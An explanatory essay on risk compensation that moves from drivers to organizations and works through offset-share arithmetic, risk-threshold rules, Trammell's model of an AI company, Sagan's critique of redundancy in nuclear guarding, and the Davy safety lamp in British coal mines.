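# Whether organizations and governments offset safety gains by taking more risk, as individuals sometimes do

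## What risk compensation is and how it is measured

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk once a safety measure has made an activity less dangerous. Economists, psychologists and road-safety researchers have studied it mostly in individuals, especially drivers. Organizations such as mining companies, space agencies and armies could also respond to a safer technology by taking more risk. For example, a mine with better ventilation can keep its crews at the old coal face or send them deeper. Whoever paid for the ventilation probably estimated its benefit by assuming the crews would stay where they were.

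### Risk compensation and three neighboring ideas

A driver who fits studded tires and then takes icy bends faster is compensating. James Hedlund, in a review lecture at an injury-prevention conference in New Delhi, wrote that people "use up" the additional safety. They may use up only part of it. Leonard Evans's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) describes a Swedish study in which researchers discreetly measured speeds on a curve. Cars with studded tires went faster than cars without them but still had more grip to spare, so their drivers had used part of the added safety to go faster and kept the rest.

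Risk homeostasis is the stronger claim that behavior adjusts until risk returns to a fixed target level. On this view, the driver with studded tires keeps speeding up until the bend feels as dangerous as it did before. Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023), in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, distinguish compensation, an observable pattern in which one behavior lowers the chance of harm and prompts another that raises it, from homeostasis, a proposed psychological mechanism that might explain the pattern. Evidence of compensation is therefore not enough to show that homeostasis is the cause.

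Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss, whether or not the activity has become safer. For example, a car owner with theft insurance parks on a dark street, though the car is as easy to steal as before. Bank deposit insurance is an institutional example. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a literature review, attributes the problem to the insurer's inability to see how much care the policyholder takes. Making people pay for their own losses removes moral hazard but not necessarily risk compensation. A driver who would die in his own crash can still take more risk because he has better tires.

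Crowding out means doing less safety work because someone else has done some, as when a household stops testing its smoke alarms once the landlord starts yearly inspections. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes this from risk compensation, in which an organization may respond to outside safety work by pushing its technology further. Accident figures alone will rarely show which has happened, since both partly offset the benefit of the outside work.

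### What researchers found in individuals

The modern argument began with Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths in the United States would have been 20 percent higher without the safety devices that federal rules had required since the 1960s. Peltzman, an economist, projected death rates forward from the years before regulation, compared them with the actual rates and found that regulation had not reduced deaths. He found the offsets "virtually complete", because the devices saved some car occupants but more pedestrians died, and nonfatal accidents also increased. In his explanation, drivers weigh the benefits of driving fast or carelessly against the chance of being killed. Safety devices lower that chance, so drivers take more risks. The theory doesn't predict how much more risk they take, so the claim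 of a complete offset depends on the accident data. Vrolix reports that Peltzman reached it both from the trend over time and from a cross-sectional analysis, which compares different cases at the same time.

Other researchers soon criticized Peltzman's 1975 study. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, contrasted it with several studies in which seat belts and federally required designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Robert Crandall and John Graham, whose 1984 study Vrolix summarizes, extended the data series to 1981 and added variables such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but far too few to cancel the safety gain. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note on Peltzman's Theory of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data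 and found little or no offset, although Garbacz later reported offsets to the benefits of seat belts in New Zealand and the United States. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman concedes that the 1975 study was "a primitive piece of work" but says his critics dispute the size of the response in particular cases, not the basic theory.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman, arguing that only measures that change how much risk people are willing to accept can reduce accidents in the long run. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people continually compare the risk they feel with the risk they will accept and act to close the gap, as a thermostat does with temperature. The standard example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply while drivers felt unsafe, then returned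 to their earlier level within about a year.

One episode of that kind fits ordinary compensation just as well, and the long-run record is hard to reconcile with a fixed target. Evans notes that American traffic deaths per unit of distance were over 900 percent higher in 1921 than in 1988, a gap too large for any plausible correction for travel speed to remove. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, reports an objection from the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik that the theory is hard to test, because its defenders can count level accidents as a correct prediction and attribute a fall to a change in the target. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, in *Risk Homeostasis Theory*, describe three ways people supposedly restore the old risk (changing how they act, switching to another mode of travel, or avoiding the hazard) and report little empirical support for them. Having three routes also makes the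 theory harder to refute, because a defender can always attribute missing compensation to a route nobody measured.

The evidence that holds up shows a partial offset, often small and sometimes absent. For example, in a study by Aranguren and colleagues, an experimenter asked more than 4,500 pedestrians in Paris for directions from a starting distance of one meter, wearing a face mask in half of the conditions. Pedestrians came between 1 and 4 centimeters closer when the experimenter wore a mask. The team then modeled contagion under deliberately unfavorable assumptions, in which a mask only halves the risk and people stand 15 centimeters closer because of it. Even then, the lost distance never cancelled out the mask's protection.

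The size of the offset also varies fairly regularly. According to Hedlund's review, as Vrolix reports it, compensation is more likely when people notice a safety measure, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behavior, and nobody controls that behavior tightly. Several researchers have also found more compensation for measures that prevent crashes than for measures that only make crashes less deadly. Evans suggests this is because drivers notice better brakes every day, but their chance of dying is so small that they hardly notice when it changes.

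### The offset share

Comparing such results requires a common measure. The offset share is the part of the expected safety gain that changed behavior cancels:

offset share = 1 − (observed fall in harm ÷ fall expected with unchanged behavior)

If a measure should cut deaths by 40 percent but cuts them by only 10 percent, it has achieved a quarter of the expected gain, and the offset share is 75 percent. A share of zero means behavior did not change the outcome, and 100 percent means the whole gain is gone. If deaths rise by 10 percent when they should have fallen by 40, the share is 125 percent. The share can also be negative, when a measure makes people more careful. Evans uses an equivalent formula, in which the actual change equals (1 + *f*) times the expected change, so the offset share is −*f*. Evans sorted 24 comparisons from road traffic by *f* and found cases all along the range,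 from gains larger than expected to measures that did harm.

The weak point of the formula is the expected fall, because if it is too high, the formula shows an offset where none exists. This can easily happen with seat belts, since estimates of their effect vary widely by method. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) compiles these estimates. Studies based on crash tests, or on comparisons of people who were in crashes, mostly put the reduction in deaths at 40 to 60 percent. Studies of state belt laws put it below 10 percent. For example, *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2023) found 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths under laws that let police stop a car for a belt violation alone.

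Maheshri and Winston take the gap as a sign that the first group of studies ignores behavior. But the two groups measure different things, so the gap alone does not imply an offset share of 80 percent or more. A crash study estimates a belt's effect on its wearer, while a law only gets some people to start wearing one. Suppose belts cut a wearer's risk of death by 45 percent and a law raises belt use from 50 to 70 percent of otherwise similar people. Deaths should then fall by about 12 percent if driving does not change. If they fall by 9 percent, the offset share is a little over 20 percent. Comparing the 9 percent fall with the 45 percent reduction for wearers would wrongly give an offset share of 80 percent.

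### Exposure and total harm

Total harm equals exposure (how much of the hazardous activity people do) multiplied by the harm per unit of exposure. A safety measure usually reduces the harm per unit, while compensation can increase either factor. A driver with better tires may take bends faster, which raises the harm per mile, or may make trips in snow that he would once have put off, which raises the number of miles.

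The table shows the effects of a measure that cuts deaths per mile by 40 percent, with every quantity set to 100 before the measure. In this example, people drive as carefully as before and change only how many miles they drive.

| | Miles | Deaths per mile | Total deaths | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the measure | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| After, same mileage | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0% |
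| After, half as many miles again | 150 | 60 | 90 | 75% |
| After, twice the miles | 200 | 60 | 120 | 150% |

An analyst who looked only at deaths per mile would report a complete success in each of the last three rows. Small improvements are especially easy to offset with extra mileage. If a measure cuts deaths per mile by 10 percent, a 10 percent rise in mileage cancels nine tenths of the reduction in total deaths.

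Aviation is a historical example of the same arithmetic. *Notes on risk compensation* observes that if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Few people would call the increase in crashes a failure of aviation safety. The offset share counts only harm and leaves out what people gained from the extra activity, so a high share shows that a forecast of lives saved was wrong, but does not by itself show that anyone chose badly. The people who gain may also not be the people who are hurt, as with Peltzman's drivers and pedestrians, so a proper count has to include harm to outsiders.

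### What would count as evidence in an organization

To show that an organization has compensated, an investigator needs evidence of a real safety gain and of a later change in behavior that the gain caused, and an estimate of what would have happened without the gain.

The first requirement, showing that the safety measure works, is easy to skip. A device that never worked leaves the same accident record as one whose benefit people offset by taking more risk. Evans cites a five-year count at 400 marked and 400 unmarked crosswalks. Relative to the number crossing, cars struck about twice as many pedestrians at the marked ones. Evans suspects that the paint made pedestrians feel safer than drivers' behavior justified. But paint can't stop a car, and if it gave no protection, those pedestrians were mistaken about their safety and had no gain to offset.

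Timing alone is weak evidence for the second requirement, because added risk can follow a safety measure without being caused by it. German insurers found higher crash rates among cars with anti-lock brakes, possibly because riskier drivers chose to buy them. This problem is worse with organizations, because a company that has already decided to work in a more dangerous place will often buy better equipment for that purpose. The equipment then arrives before the added risk, even though the company decided to take the risk first. One advantage of studying organizations is that they leave minutes, budgets and memos, in which managers sometimes explain why they thought a riskier plan had become acceptable.

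The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without the safety measure, and most of the dispute over Peltzman was about this estimate. Later researchers had better comparisons. States passed belt laws in different years, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not, and in Paris the experimenters decided when to wear the mask. NASA and the US Army have no such comparison group, because there is only one of each. Their accident rates also change with budgets, wars and demand, any of which can raise exposure independently of a safety measure. Maheshri and Winston criticize road research for relying on police reports of crashes, which omit trips that ended safely. Studies of organizations are open to the same criticism, since many begin with a disaster and work backward, and a firm that received the same equipment, did not change its behavior and had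 no accident seldom prompts an inquiry.

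## How an organization differs from a driver

A driver with better tires decides alone how fast to take a bend, and he could be hurt if the car leaves the road. In a mine with better ventilation, an engineer chooses the fans, an executive sets the production target, a foreman assigns the crews, and the miners breathe the air. Dividing the decision among several people creates pressures that no driver faces to offset the safety gain by taking more risk, but it also creates some obstacles to doing so.

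### Pressures and obstacles

If a mining executive's bonus depends on tonnage, the executive earns more when crews dig deeper but won't be underground if the roof falls. The executive therefore has less reason than a miner to keep an improvement, such as new ventilation fans, as extra safety. This is moral hazard, and it adds to risk compensation only if the company takes more risk because of the new fans.

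Targets and budgets also encourage organizations to turn safety gains into output, and some organizations plan this more openly than most drivers do. A safety margin is the distance between how a system is run and the point at which it fails. To a planner who needs 5 percent more output next year, an unused margin looks like capacity the company has already paid for. Air traffic control is a well-documented example. Once aircraft could hold their altitude more accurately, aviation authorities cut the standard vertical distance between them above about 29,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000 feet in one region after another. UN News' *In milestone, UN aviation agency reduces separation level on flight paths* (2003) quotes the agency's promise of "considerable economic, environmental and passenger service benefits" from one such cut. An advisory group to the US Federal Aviation Administration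 (FAA) later planned further reductions. The FAA's *Separation Standards Working Group Final Report* (2006) forecast that air traffic would grow by 100 to 200 percent by 2025, and proposed using better navigation and surveillance to fly aircraft closer together without reducing safety.

Organizations can also use the same safety margin twice. Suppose engineers design a pump to run at 20 percent above its normal load. The operations department raises the load by 15 percent because the design allows it. The maintenance department, citing the same 20 percent, doubles the time between inspections. Each decision would be reasonable if the other department had not used the margin.

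However, people in organizations work under tighter control than most drivers do, and Hedlund's review listed loose control as one of the conditions for compensation. If a mine fits its trucks with speed limiters, their drivers can't respond to better brakes by going faster. Someone has to change a written rule before anyone can use the safety margin it protects, and inspectors may object. A company is also liable for some of the harm it causes, and its safety staff have a professional interest in opposing added risk.

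An organization can take years to respond to a safety gain, whereas a driver can respond to new tires on the first trip. The FAA's advisory group found that aircraft separation standards had evolved over 50 years, mostly from judgment and past experience, although navigation, communication and surveillance had improved markedly since the current standards were set. Aviation had therefore left part of its safety gain unused for years.

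However, written rules can exaggerate how much control an organization has. The design researcher Don Norman argues that the most dedicated workers defeat safety measures that get in the way of the job. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), he gives the example of staff who prop open locked doors with waste baskets.

### Rules that permit anything below a risk threshold

In many organizations, analysts formally estimate the risk of an activity, and managers or regulators permit it if the estimate is below a threshold. This process can produce risk compensation automatically, even though it seems to hinder it.

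Suppose a regulator limits the expected number of deaths at a plant each year. The most the plant may produce is then

maximum exposure = limit ÷ harm per unit of exposure

Suppose a rule limits a plant's expected deaths. If new equipment halves the expected deaths per unit, the plant may produce twice as much. A plant held back only by the limit will double its output, which returns expected deaths to the limit and offsets 100 percent of the safety gain. Risk homeostasis predicts the same outcome, but it assumes that people have a target level of risk, whereas here the rule sets the target. The offset occurs only if the limit is what restricts output, so a plant producing a third of its permitted output because it has few customers would keep the whole safety gain.

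Many thresholds apply to a rate instead of a total, which allows even more compensation. The *BOBASMA Horizontal Safety Monitoring Report*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, checks traffic over the Bay of Bengal and nearby seas against a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours. If flight hours double at the same accident rate, expected accidents double too, but the traffic still meets the target. An authority could use better navigation to space aircraft more closely until the rate rose back to the target, then admit more traffic at that rate. Total expected accidents would then be higher than before the improvement.

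Banks show how closely a large organization can follow a threshold. A bank's Value-at-Risk is the loss it should exceed only with a small fixed probability, such as 1 percent. Suppose a bank keeps its Value-at-Risk equal to its equity of $10 billion. If measured risk is 5 cents per dollar of assets, the bank can hold $200 billion of assets. If measured risk falls to 4 cents, it can borrow another $50 billion to buy more assets. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, examined eight of the largest American banks and brokers and found behavior close to this rule. Measured risk per dollar of assets swung widely, rising by more than five standard deviations in the financial crisis, but the ratio of Value-at-Risk to equity moved much less because the banks adjusted their borrowing.

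The comparison with safety measures is imperfect, because a calm market lowers measured risk without anyone having made banking safer, and the calm may not last. The banks' behavior also shows an advantage of thresholds, since they force an organization to cut back when measured risk rises. For banks this had a drawback, because they withdrew credit when the financial system was under the most stress.

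A threshold also depends on the quality of the risk estimate. The FAA's advisory group wrote that evidence about blunders, meaning gross deviations from an aircraft's assigned path, was mostly anecdotal, and that the lack of data had produced overly conservative standards. If so, better data could justify closer spacing without any change to the aircraft. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous, because the rule then permits more activity than its designers intended.

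A regulator can avoid the automatic offset by fixing something other than risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares two kinds of rule for a company developing advanced AI. Under a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, the company slows down just enough to stay at the ceiling, so more productive safety research lets it move faster. Under a rule that fixes how much computing power goes to each kind of research, the development dates stay the same and more productive safety research lowers the risk. But the second rule doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety, because the schedule doesn't slow down if the safety research turns out to be unproductive.

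### Trammell's model of a single actor

An organization with no threshold to obey may still respond to a safety gain by taking more risk, simply because that has become the better choice. The economist Philip Trammell sets out a model of such a choice in *Notes on risk compensation*, using an AI company as the example. People outside the company first do an amount of safety work, *S*. The company then chooses *C*, which is how hard it pushes the technology, either by making it more capable or by using it more widely. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is

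survival = e^(−C/S)

The company's payoff is 0 if there is a catastrophe and *C* + *k* if there is not. Since *C* is 0 for a company that leaves the technology alone, *k* is the value of going without it. A positive *k* means that going without is better than the catastrophe. The expected payoff is therefore

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

To find the best *C*, differentiate this with respect to *C* and set the result to zero:

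e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The first factor is never zero, so the bracket must be, which gives *C* + *k* = *S*, or

C = S − k

If *S* is less than *k*, the technology is too dangerous to be worth using and the best choice is *C* = 0. Otherwise, putting *C* = *S* − *k* into the survival formula gives

survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))

When *k* is positive, this falls as *S* rises. The table shows survival at four levels of safety work. In the last column, the company can't push *C* above 1.

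| Safety work *S* | Chosen *C* (*k* = 1, no cap) | Survival (*k* = 1, no cap) | Survival (*k* = 0, no cap) | Survival (*k* = 1, *C* capped at 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 37% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 37% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 37% | 88% |

With *k* = 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would raise the probability of survival from 61 to 78 percent if the company kept *C* at 1. Instead, the company raises *C* to 3, and the probability of survival falls to 47 percent. The probability of catastrophe therefore rises by 13 percentage points instead of falling by 17, so the offset share is about 178 percent.

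The company is maximizing its expected payoff. It raises *C* until the proportional gain in payoff from a little more, 1/(*C* + *k*), equals the proportional loss of survival, 1/*S*. Doubling *S* halves that loss, so *C* + *k* must also double, from 2 to 4. Because *k* is fixed at 1, *C* has to triple. Risk depends on *C*/*S*, so it rises. If *k* were 0, *C* would only double, and survival would stay at 37 percent however much safety work the company did. In effect, *k* is what the company already has to lose. It matters more when the technology offers little, and less as the possible winnings grow. The company's expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9, but anyone who shares the danger without sharing the winnings is worse off.

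The cap matters because the company can compensate only if safety concerns are holding it back. Once *C* reaches its maximum, the company can no longer offset further safety work, and survival rises as one would naively expect. The law, the technology or a lack of customers may limit *C*. *Notes on risk compensation* contrasts airliners with stock-car racing. Even the most reckless flying would save passengers only a little time and money, so airlines already do nearly as much as they would want to. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is noticeably more likely to win, and studies of racing have found especially strong compensation. With a cap, survival first falls as the technology becomes safe enough to use and then recovers, as the last column shows.

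When an organization responds slowly to a safety gain, the safety work looks more effective at first than it turns out to be, though the early benefit is real. If the company takes three years to raise *C* from 1 to 3, survival is 78 percent during those years and then falls to 47 percent. Researchers who stopped measuring after two years would conclude that the safety work had succeeded. Slow decisions may therefore explain some findings of little compensation in organizations, and researchers can test this only by following an organization for longer than its planning cycle.

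Misperception can raise or lower survival. If the company doesn't notice that *S* has risen from 2 to 4, it leaves *C* at 1 and everyone gets the full benefit. If it thinks *S* has risen to 8, it chooses *C* = 7 and survival falls to 17 percent. Even a worthless safety measure can do harm: if *S* is still 2 but the company believes it is 4, it chooses *C* = 3, and survival drops from 61 to 22 percent. A company that always believes *S* is twice its true value runs more risk at every level of safety work, but extra safety work still changes survival in the same direction as it would if the company judged *S* correctly.

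The same algebra applies when a company doesn't bear the harm. Suppose outsiders suffer the whole loss from a catastrophe, leaving the company no worse off than if it had never used the technology. It then makes the same choices as if *k* were 0, and survival is 37 percent at every level of safety work. That is lower than any figure in the *k* = 1 column, yet the offset share has fallen from 178 to 100 percent. A company that escapes the harm is therefore more dangerous, but it doesn't necessarily offset more of a safety gain, because it was already taking more risk beforehand.

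These results depend on the shape of the survival curve. In the model, doubling *S* lets the company double *C* at the same risk, so safety work reduces the risk added by pushing harder. Some other curves have a similar effect. If survival is 1 − *C*²/*S* and *k* = 0, the company chooses a *C* that keeps survival at two thirds regardless of *S*. But some safety work mainly protects modest uses of a technology and does little for extreme ones, as when a guard rail protects people walking along a platform but not those who climb over it. Such work gives the company less reason to push harder. Trammell presents the model as a way to think about particular cases and doesn't claim that it measures any of them. The model also leaves out rivals, who may give a company further reasons to push.

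### Sagan's three ways extra protection can fail

Trammell treats an organization as a single decision-maker. The political scientist Scott Sagan was more interested in how an organization's members and machines affect one another. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American nuclear facilities hurried to deploy more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the facilities less secure. The extra guards were a form of redundancy, meaning spare components that can take over if others fail, and Sagan described three ways redundancy can backfire.

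In a common-mode error, one fault disables all the components, and each added component is another possible source of that fault. Sagan illustrates this with jet engines, assuming that 40 percent of engine failures also destroy the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. Suppose, unrealistically, that each engine fails on one flight in ten and that a plane can fly on any one engine. With one engine, the plane crashes on 10 percent of flights. A second engine cuts that to about 8 percent, but a third raises it to more than 11 percent, because the added risk of a failure that spreads outweighs the benefit of another spare. If failures never spread, three engines would reduce the crash rate to 0.1 percent.

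For guards, the equivalent of an engine fire is an insider who helps the attackers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. But that figure doesn't show that facilities with larger guard forces have more thefts.

Social shirking occurs when people do less because they expect others to do the work. It is a form of crowding out that affects people but not equipment such as spare engines. Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. He suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the error. A single failure can't establish that, but psychologists have studied the underlying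 tendency at length. In *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, Shepperd (1993) reviews research on people who pool their efforts and attributes the lost effort to low motivation, for example when people see no link between their own contribution and the result.

Sagan's third mechanism, overcompensation, is the same as risk compensation. Most organizations face pressure both to produce and to be safe, and an extra layer of protection can lead them to increase production in dangerous ways. Overcompensation is the only one of the three mechanisms in which the extra protection may work as intended and still fail to lower the risk.

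Matthew Bunn (2004), a nuclear security researcher, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He agreed that guards affect one another and added reasons why a rushed expansion could weaken them, including long shifts, hasty background checks and low pay. But larger numbers can make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a stronger force might stand and fight. A larger force can also post guards in pairs, so that no insider works alone. One traitor is a serious problem when five guards face three attackers, but probably not when twenty do.

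Bunn also showed how much Sagan's result on shirking depends on an arbitrary assumption. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, its effectiveness peaks at 84 percent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to almost 100 percent and stays there well beyond fifteen guards. There were no public data to show which assumption was most realistic.

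Bunn suggested collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security* reports that these exercises have since become more common, going from about one every eight years at each American plant to about one every three years after 2001. They are a poor test of shirking, though, because the guards know when an exercise is taking place. They also don't test for overcompensation, which would appear in what a plant's managers decide to do with their stronger guard force. Bunn's comment does not address those decisions.

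In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) used a computer simulation to test all three mechanisms. Common-mode error made the system backfire, but overcompensation did not. Social shirking made the system inefficient and worsened the effect of common-mode error.

In an earlier conference version, Ghaffarzadegan simulates two facilities that need ten guards and have eight. Managers notice the shortfall after a delay and hire until security seems adequate. This works when the simulation includes no other effects. To represent common-mode error, the simulation makes infiltration more likely once there are more guards than supervisors can control. Security improves, then falls, and the managers respond by hiring more guards, which makes infiltration worse. Expanding supervision along with the guard force solves the problem. If shirking is the only added effect, the managers reach their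 goal but need many more guards.

In the simulation, managers overcompensate by opening new facilities and running existing ones harder when security looks good. Facilities and guards then increase together, while security stays near its target. When infiltration is also possible, overcompensation reduces the damage at first, because managers cut back operations when they see a security gap. Over a longer period, though, the system expands until infiltration can cause it to decline, and starting with weaker terrorists only delays this.

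The finding that overcompensation does not backfire depends partly on how the simulation measures security. It divides the strength of the guard force by the strength its facilities require. If managers double the number of facilities and guard each one as well as before, this ratio stays the same, but terrorists have twice as many places to attack. If the simulation measured total expected harm instead, the added exposure would offset some or all of the benefit of better guarding.

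The simulated managers also learn about every shortfall, about six months late on average, and correct it. This probably makes overcompensation look more manageable than it is. Attacks on nuclear plants are so rare that real managers could expand for decades without learning that their guards were no longer adequate.

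## Industrial safety: the miner's lamp and workplace inspections

In Trammell's model, a company offsets a safety gain only if danger was holding it back. Coal owners in the north-east of England were in that position in 1815. Steam engines for pumping and hoisting had let them sink deeper pits, where the seams held more firedamp, the miners' name for methane. Air that is roughly 5 to 15 percent firedamp can explode when it meets a flame, and most miners worked by candlelight. On May 25, 1812, an explosion at Felling colliery near Gateshead killed 92 men and boys. Local campaigners formed a society to prevent such accidents, and in 1815 they asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help.

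### What the lamp made possible

Davy enclosed a lamp's flame in a cylinder of fine wire gauze. Firedamp could pass through the mesh and burn inside, but the metal spread the heat over a large area, so the outside of the gauze stayed too cool to ignite the gas around it. According to *Davy Lamp* in Grace's Guide, the lamp was also a crude gas detector, because its flame burned higher and with a blue tinge in firedamp. Frank James's *Safety Underground* (2015) describes the first underground test, in January 1816, as entirely successful. George Stephenson, then a colliery engineer, had built a similar lamp at almost the same time.

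Until then, owners of gassy pits had relied mainly on ventilation. John Buddle, the leading mine manager in the region, wrote in 1813 that he sent up to about 7,000 cubic feet of air a minute through his gassy pits, and that more machinery would do nothing further to prevent explosions. According to Boyd's *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879), a history of British mining law, Buddle told a House of Lords committee in 1829 that more miners had died since the lamp came in than in a corresponding period before it. He attributed this to the mines becoming deeper and more extensive, and to the lamp making it possible for crews to work the pillars, the blocks of coal that miners had left standing to hold up the roof.

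Buddle's remark about the pillars is the best evidence of risk compensation in this case, because he managed pits before and after 1815 and linked a particular dangerous practice to the lamp. An instruction book for colliers, which the Royal Commission on Children in the Mines printed in 1842, supports his remark. According to the book, firedamp had been "an almost insurmountable obstacle" to working many collieries until Davy's discovery.

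Depth is weaker evidence, because pits were getting deeper before the safety lamp existed. By 1829 the deepest working shaft Buddle knew of was 180 fathoms (about 330 meters), according to the *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, and crews often went deeper along sloping tunnels. The lamp made such depths less dangerous, but owners also needed pumps and winding engines to mine that deep, and demand for coal was growing. Boyd puts British coal output at 10 million tons in 1800 and 15 million in 1816, so it had grown by half before the lamp could have made much difference.

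### Did owners put off ventilation?

Some modern accounts go further than Buddle did. Edwards, in *The Miners' Safety Lamp*, writes that explosions increased after 1815 partly because owners delayed installing equipment to extract gas and partly because the lamp encouraged them to reopen dangerous pits. Grace's Guide also attributes the increase to reopened mines. Neither names a reopened pit or gives figures for the increase.

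Reopening a pit because of the lamp would be risk compensation, while putting off ventilation because of it would be closer to crowding out. Owners had reasons to prefer the lamp. According to Edwards, miners bought their own lamps, while the owner would have had to pay for a new shaft or furnace. Owners also escaped much of the cost of an explosion, a moral hazard that existed with or without the lamp. James notes that when an inquest ruled a disaster an accident, as one did after 95 men and boys died at Haswell colliery in 1844, the owners did not have to compensate the families.

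The little evidence on airflow suggests the opposite. In 1829 Buddle considered 18,000 cubic feet a minute necessary in one of his collieries, about two and a half times what he had thought sufficient in 1813. He did not treat the lamp as a replacement for ventilation, though he was probably a better engineer than most. The newer mine may also have been much larger, so each miner did not necessarily get more fresh air.

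Other owners were negligent. Museum Wales' *Children in Coal Mines* reproduces findings from 1842 that many mines neglected the most ordinary precautions, and that owners almost everywhere relied on very young children to close ventilation doors. The Spectator, reviewing an inquiry into mine accidents in 1843, listed three explosions that followed when a child left a door open. They killed 34, 30 and 9 people. However, this does not show that owners had been more careful before 1815. To show that lamps crowded out ventilation work, a historian would need to find owners who dropped or postponed that work because their miners now had lamps.

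### What the death records show

A House of Commons committee tried to count mining deaths in 1835. According to Boyd, it reported 447 deaths in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after, a rise of 20 percent. The committee attributed the rise to larger output, more extensive workings and the opening of gassier seams.

These totals are unreliable. The committee admitted that it had failed to get accurate numbers, and many counties sent none. Part of the rise may also come from better counting, since coroners seldom held inquests on dead miners before 1814 and often held them afterwards. A few disasters also affect the totals heavily. The 92 deaths at Felling equal a fifth of the earlier total, and an explosion at Wallsend killed 102 people while the committee was still sitting.

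Deaths per ton almost certainly fell. If output grew steadily from 10 million tons in 1800 to 15 million in 1816, it averaged about 12.5 million. Deaths were 20 percent higher over the next 18 years, so the rate per ton fell if output in those years averaged more than about 15 million tons, the level it had already reached in 1816. This calculation compares national tonnage with an incomplete count of deaths, but James's figures for the north-east alone support it. Deaths per million tons there rose steeply until 1815, fell just as steeply, and then declined gradually, except in 1844, the year of the Haswell explosion. The estimated death rate per miner in the north-east also fell between 1813 and 1842, largely because gas was better controlled.

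The sources conflict less than they seem to, because total deaths from explosions could rise in a growing industry even as deaths per ton of coal fell. Growth had a similar effect in France much later. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, report that the annual number of deaths in French coal mines hardly changed between 1885 and the turn of the century. Over roughly that time the workforce grew by two thirds and output nearly doubled, so each miner's risk of death fell by about 40 percent and deaths per ton fell by almost half.

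Whether British mine owners offset the lamp's benefit depends on how many miners would have died without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the lamp would have halved that number if owners had mined as they would have without it. Owners would then have offset some of the benefit if more than half that number died.

| Deaths over 18 years without the lamp | Expected with the lamp and unchanged plans | Recorded | Offset share |
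|---|---|---|---|
| 447 (same as before) | 224 | 538 | 141% |
| 715 (60 percent more) | 358 | 538 | 50% |
| 894 (twice as many) | 447 | 538 | 20% |

Anyone who compares 538 with 447 and concludes that the lamp increased deaths is implicitly assuming the first row. That row is the least plausible of the three, since output and deaths per ton were both rising before 1815. The other two fit the evidence better, but we can't tell from the records which is right. The offset was probably substantial, given what Buddle said about the pillars, but there is no good reason to think it exceeded the lamp's benefit.

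### A faulty lamp is a different problem

The lamp was also less safe than its admirers believed, so owners had a smaller safety gain to offset. The 1835 committee had every known type tested at a laboratory in London, and gas exploded inside all of them except a model by Upton and Roberts. The gauze rusted in damp mines. According to Edwards, both Davy's and Stephenson's lamps became unsafe in fast currents of air, so improving a mine's ventilation could make its lamps more dangerous. Murray and Silvestre add that moving air put out the early lamps, and miners sometimes tried to relight them near gas rather than walk as far as three miles to a lamp shop.

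The lamp's dim light caused a different problem. The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety* reprints an argument that most accidents were falls in the pit and that poor light made them more likely. Buddle had also thought that ordinary accidents did more harm than explosions. A lamp could therefore prevent an explosion but contribute to a death under falling rock, even if no one chose to take more risk.

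Not every miner used a safety lamp. In *On the Safety Lamp for Preventing Explosions in Mines*, Davy denied that miners and owners had been slow to adopt it. But the 1835 committee thought that the owners of some mines still lit by ordinary means should make their workers use it. When Michael Faraday inspected Haswell after the 1844 explosion, he discovered he was sitting on a bag of gunpowder near a naked candle. Deaths in candlelit workings are evidence of how people responded to the lamp only if the owner opened those workings because of it.

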